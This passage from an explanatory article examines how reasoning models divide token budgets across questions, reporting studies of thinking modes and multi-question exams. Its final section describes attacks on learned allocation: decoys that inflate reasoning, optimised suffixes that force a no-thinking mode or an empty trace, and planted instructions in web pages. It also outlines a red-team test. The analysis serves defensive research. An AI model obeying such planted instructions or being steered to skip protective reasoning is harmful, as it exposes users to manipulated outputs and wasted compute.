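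Even these figures are generous, because Tan and colleagues picked the best threshold for DEER and the uncertainty measure by hand. No method worked best on every model and benchmark. Some of the apparent gains on AIME may also be due to chance, since the accuracies are all multiples of one fifteenth and an improvement of 6.7 points could be a single problem.

On a 32-billion-parameter model, the choice of mode often made little difference because the no-thinking mode didn't shorten the output. On AIME, no-thinking outputs averaged 13,933 tokens, compared with 11,155 for full reasoning. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model restarts its reasoning when given a ready-made trace, much like the leakage of reasoning into answers described earlier.

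None of the methods Tan and colleagues tested learned its choice by reinforcement learning, so their results don't contradict those of Kassenaar and colleagues. Training can teach a model which kinds of question tend to need long reasoning, but it can't supply information that appears only after the work begins, such as a simplification that makes a difficult-looking problem easy. A model could instead revise its choice during the trace, but the three-mode design doesn't allow a switch from Short to Long.

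### Several problems sharing one budget

Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens to divide among three questions, and gets no points for a question unless it spends the number of tokens that question requires.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8,000 | 50% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 4,000 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 4,000 | 80% | 0.60 |

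Question 1 is worth the most points but is the worst use of the token budget. Working in order uses 8,000 tokens on it and leaves too few for either of the others, so the expected score is 2.5. Skipping it leaves enough for questions 2 and 3, and the expected score rises to 4.8.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such choices, using exams of 5, 10 and 20 mathematics problems, with 50 exams of each length. The model saw every question, its point value and the total token budget, and was told to maximise its score. It could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. It wrote one trace for the whole exam and gave its answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget.

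The seven models were two distilled from R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Fan and colleagues reused the exams with different question orders and point values. They estimated the tokens used on each question by splitting the trace wherever the model named a question.

The table gives average correlations across the models. A correlation of 1 means that the two quantities always rise together, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. The rows for position control for difficulty, and the row for difficulty controls for position.

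| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Order of work and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly answered the questions in order, and point values barely affected that order or how much reasoning each question received. They reasoned more on difficult questions, but this relationship weakened as the exam got longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model keeps reasoning once it has started a hard question, rather than deciding beforehand to spend more on it.

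Part of the correlation with position would arise even without a preference for early questions, because a model that works in order and runs out of tokens spends nothing on the last ones. The result may also reflect an inability to track the budget, since an untrained model in the budget internalization experiments hardly responded to the size of its stated budget. A model that doesn't predict it will run out has no reason to start with the most valuable questions. Either problem could produce the same bad score, but giving the model a count of its remaining tokens might fix only its failure to track the budget.

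On the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on an average of 8.1 questions and V4 Flash on 4.7. Working on so few questions could still be sensible if the models had picked the best ones. To check, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They calculated each question's value as its points divided by the tokens the model used, or zero if the model answered incorrectly.

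In one set of 10-question exams, 59% of the questions that models worked on were among the best by this measure, the same share that random selection would give, but 76% were among the earliest in the exam. About 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when given them on their own. This is a rough estimate of waste, because a model might solve a question it failed once, and it could not have known the result in advance.

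### What changing the prompt or the order did

Fan and colleagues also told models that the questions differed in difficulty and in how much reasoning they needed, and that they should plan how much to use. On 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on from 40% to 54%, but it hardly changed which questions they prioritized. The correlation between the order in which they worked on questions and the questions' position on the exam fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, and the weak correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. V4 Pro followed the printed order even more closely. A hint that the model could skip questions helped less than the instruction to plan, and a hint to recheck answers was slightly harmful.

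When easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by an average of 16 to 19 percentage points. Both models still tended to follow the printed order, so they used their tokens on hard questions worth few points. The smaller models mostly lost little or nothing. Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards through these exams, while the smallest distilled model followed the printed order but scored below 20% whichever questions came first.

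Developers can avoid some of the loss by dividing the budget themselves. Fan and colleagues compared the shared budget with separate requests that each received an equal part of it. With the shared budget, models scored an average of 2.6 points higher on 5 questions, 0.4 lower on 10 and 5.0 lower on 20. All seven models did worse with the shared budget on 20 questions. Separate requests also stop one question from distracting the model from another, so the equal budgets may not explain the whole difference.

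A smaller test with programming questions had similar results. Models followed the printed order almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. The budget of 3,000 tokens was enough for only about three typical questions, so planning could do little to increase coverage. The choice of questions still mattered, but the models again ignored the points.

### Training allocation and testing a plan

ROI-Reasoning and TRIAGE, both from 2026, deal with budgets shared across questions. As Fan and colleagues describe them, ROI-Reasoning trains a model to solve or skip each question under a total token limit, but keeps the questions in a fixed order, while TRIAGE tests a model by evaluating the plan it commits to before it starts.

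In the 10,000-token example, a model with ROI-Reasoning's choices could skip question 1 and earn the 4.8 points, so the fixed order would not lower its score. A TRIAGE-style plan could divide the tokens the same way. But a model that plans in advance, or decides only once whether to solve or skip a question, does not make full use of what it learns while working.

Suppose the first 2,000 tokens on question 1 reveal whether the model will solve it. If it will, the model spends another 6,000 and earns 5 points. If it won't, the model spends the remaining 8,000 on questions 2 and 3, for an expected score of 4.8. Each case has a 50% chance, so the strategy averages 4.9 points, slightly more than the 4.8 from the best fixed plan. If question 1 were worth 8 points, the strategy would average 6.4, while the best fixed plan would still average 4.8.

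The exams by Fan and colleagues allow this kind of revision but don't train models to do it. They also can't distinguish a bad plan from a good one that the model fails to follow, whereas TRIAGE evaluates the plan separately. A model trained to allocate its budget would need to do well on both tests.

### Whether learned allocation survives hostile problems

An attacker can exploit the features a model uses to recognise difficult problems, for example by adding a decoy that makes a simple request look laborious or a suffix that makes a dangerous one look trivial. Kassenaar and colleagues and Fan and colleagues did not include attacks in their training or tests, so their results don't establish whether a model that learns to allocate reasoning on ordinary problems would still allocate it well under attack.

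The exams that put hard questions first are the closest test of how models handle a planted decoy. Fan and colleagues call this order adversarial, though they didn't search for inputs that would mislead a particular model. The two strongest models lost a large part of their scores just because ordinary questions were reordered. A planted decoy would probably be a harder test, because the attacker can also disguise it as necessary work.

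With learned modes, an attacker may only need to change the first token the model outputs. On GSM8K, the three-mode model averaged 459 tokens and the Long-only model 1,665, so inputs that made the three-mode model always choose Long could more than triple its output, even without a difficult decoy. An optimised suffix might also make the model choose NoThink. Similar suffixes have already made models write an empty trace, which required two markers rather than one token. These attacks on learned modes are untested.

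Keeping the caps after training would limit the damage. Kassenaar and colleagues removed them for evaluation, but a developer could stop every NoThink response at 1,024 tokens. A decoy would then have to switch the model out of NoThink to waste more than that. The cap would not help when an attacker had pushed a request that needed careful reasoning into NoThink.

Training on ordinary problems can also teach a model to skip reasoning that protects against rare attacks. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and reasoning raises accuracy on simple web lookups from 98% to 99%, a benefit of 0.01 points per request. Suppose also that one page in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, that following it loses 100 points, and that reasoning lowers the chance of following it from 20% to 10%. This protection adds 0.001 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.01 points per request, for a total benefit of 0.02. If the penalty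 for reasoning is 0.015 points, reasoning is worth doing, but a model trained only on clean pages will learn to skip it.

To correct this, the developer could include attacks in training and penalise the model when they succeed. The training would also need genuine problems of similar length and appearance. If every long calculation inside a document is a decoy, the model may learn to ignore long calculations, including those the user wants. The developer would also have to keep adding new attacks, because a model trained on a fixed set learns to recognise only those examples.

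Earlier results on related training are not encouraging. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning only partly defended against their suffixes, and the reward Lee and colleagues added helped far more with unrelated documents than with distractors resembling the question. Neither experiment trained a model to divide a budget, but both suggest that a model can learn to handle obvious distractions while remaining vulnerable to a well-disguised one.

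A direct test could run the three-mode model and its original version on the same requests, with and without decoys and suffixes. It would record the chosen mode, the number of tokens generated, and whether the answer was correct and safe. The attacker should be able to search for new prompts against the trained model, since those that fooled the original may no longer be the most effective. The comparison should also include a baseline that chooses modes at random but generates the same average number of tokens as the trained model. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to generate fewer tokens might appear to have learned to recognise attacks.
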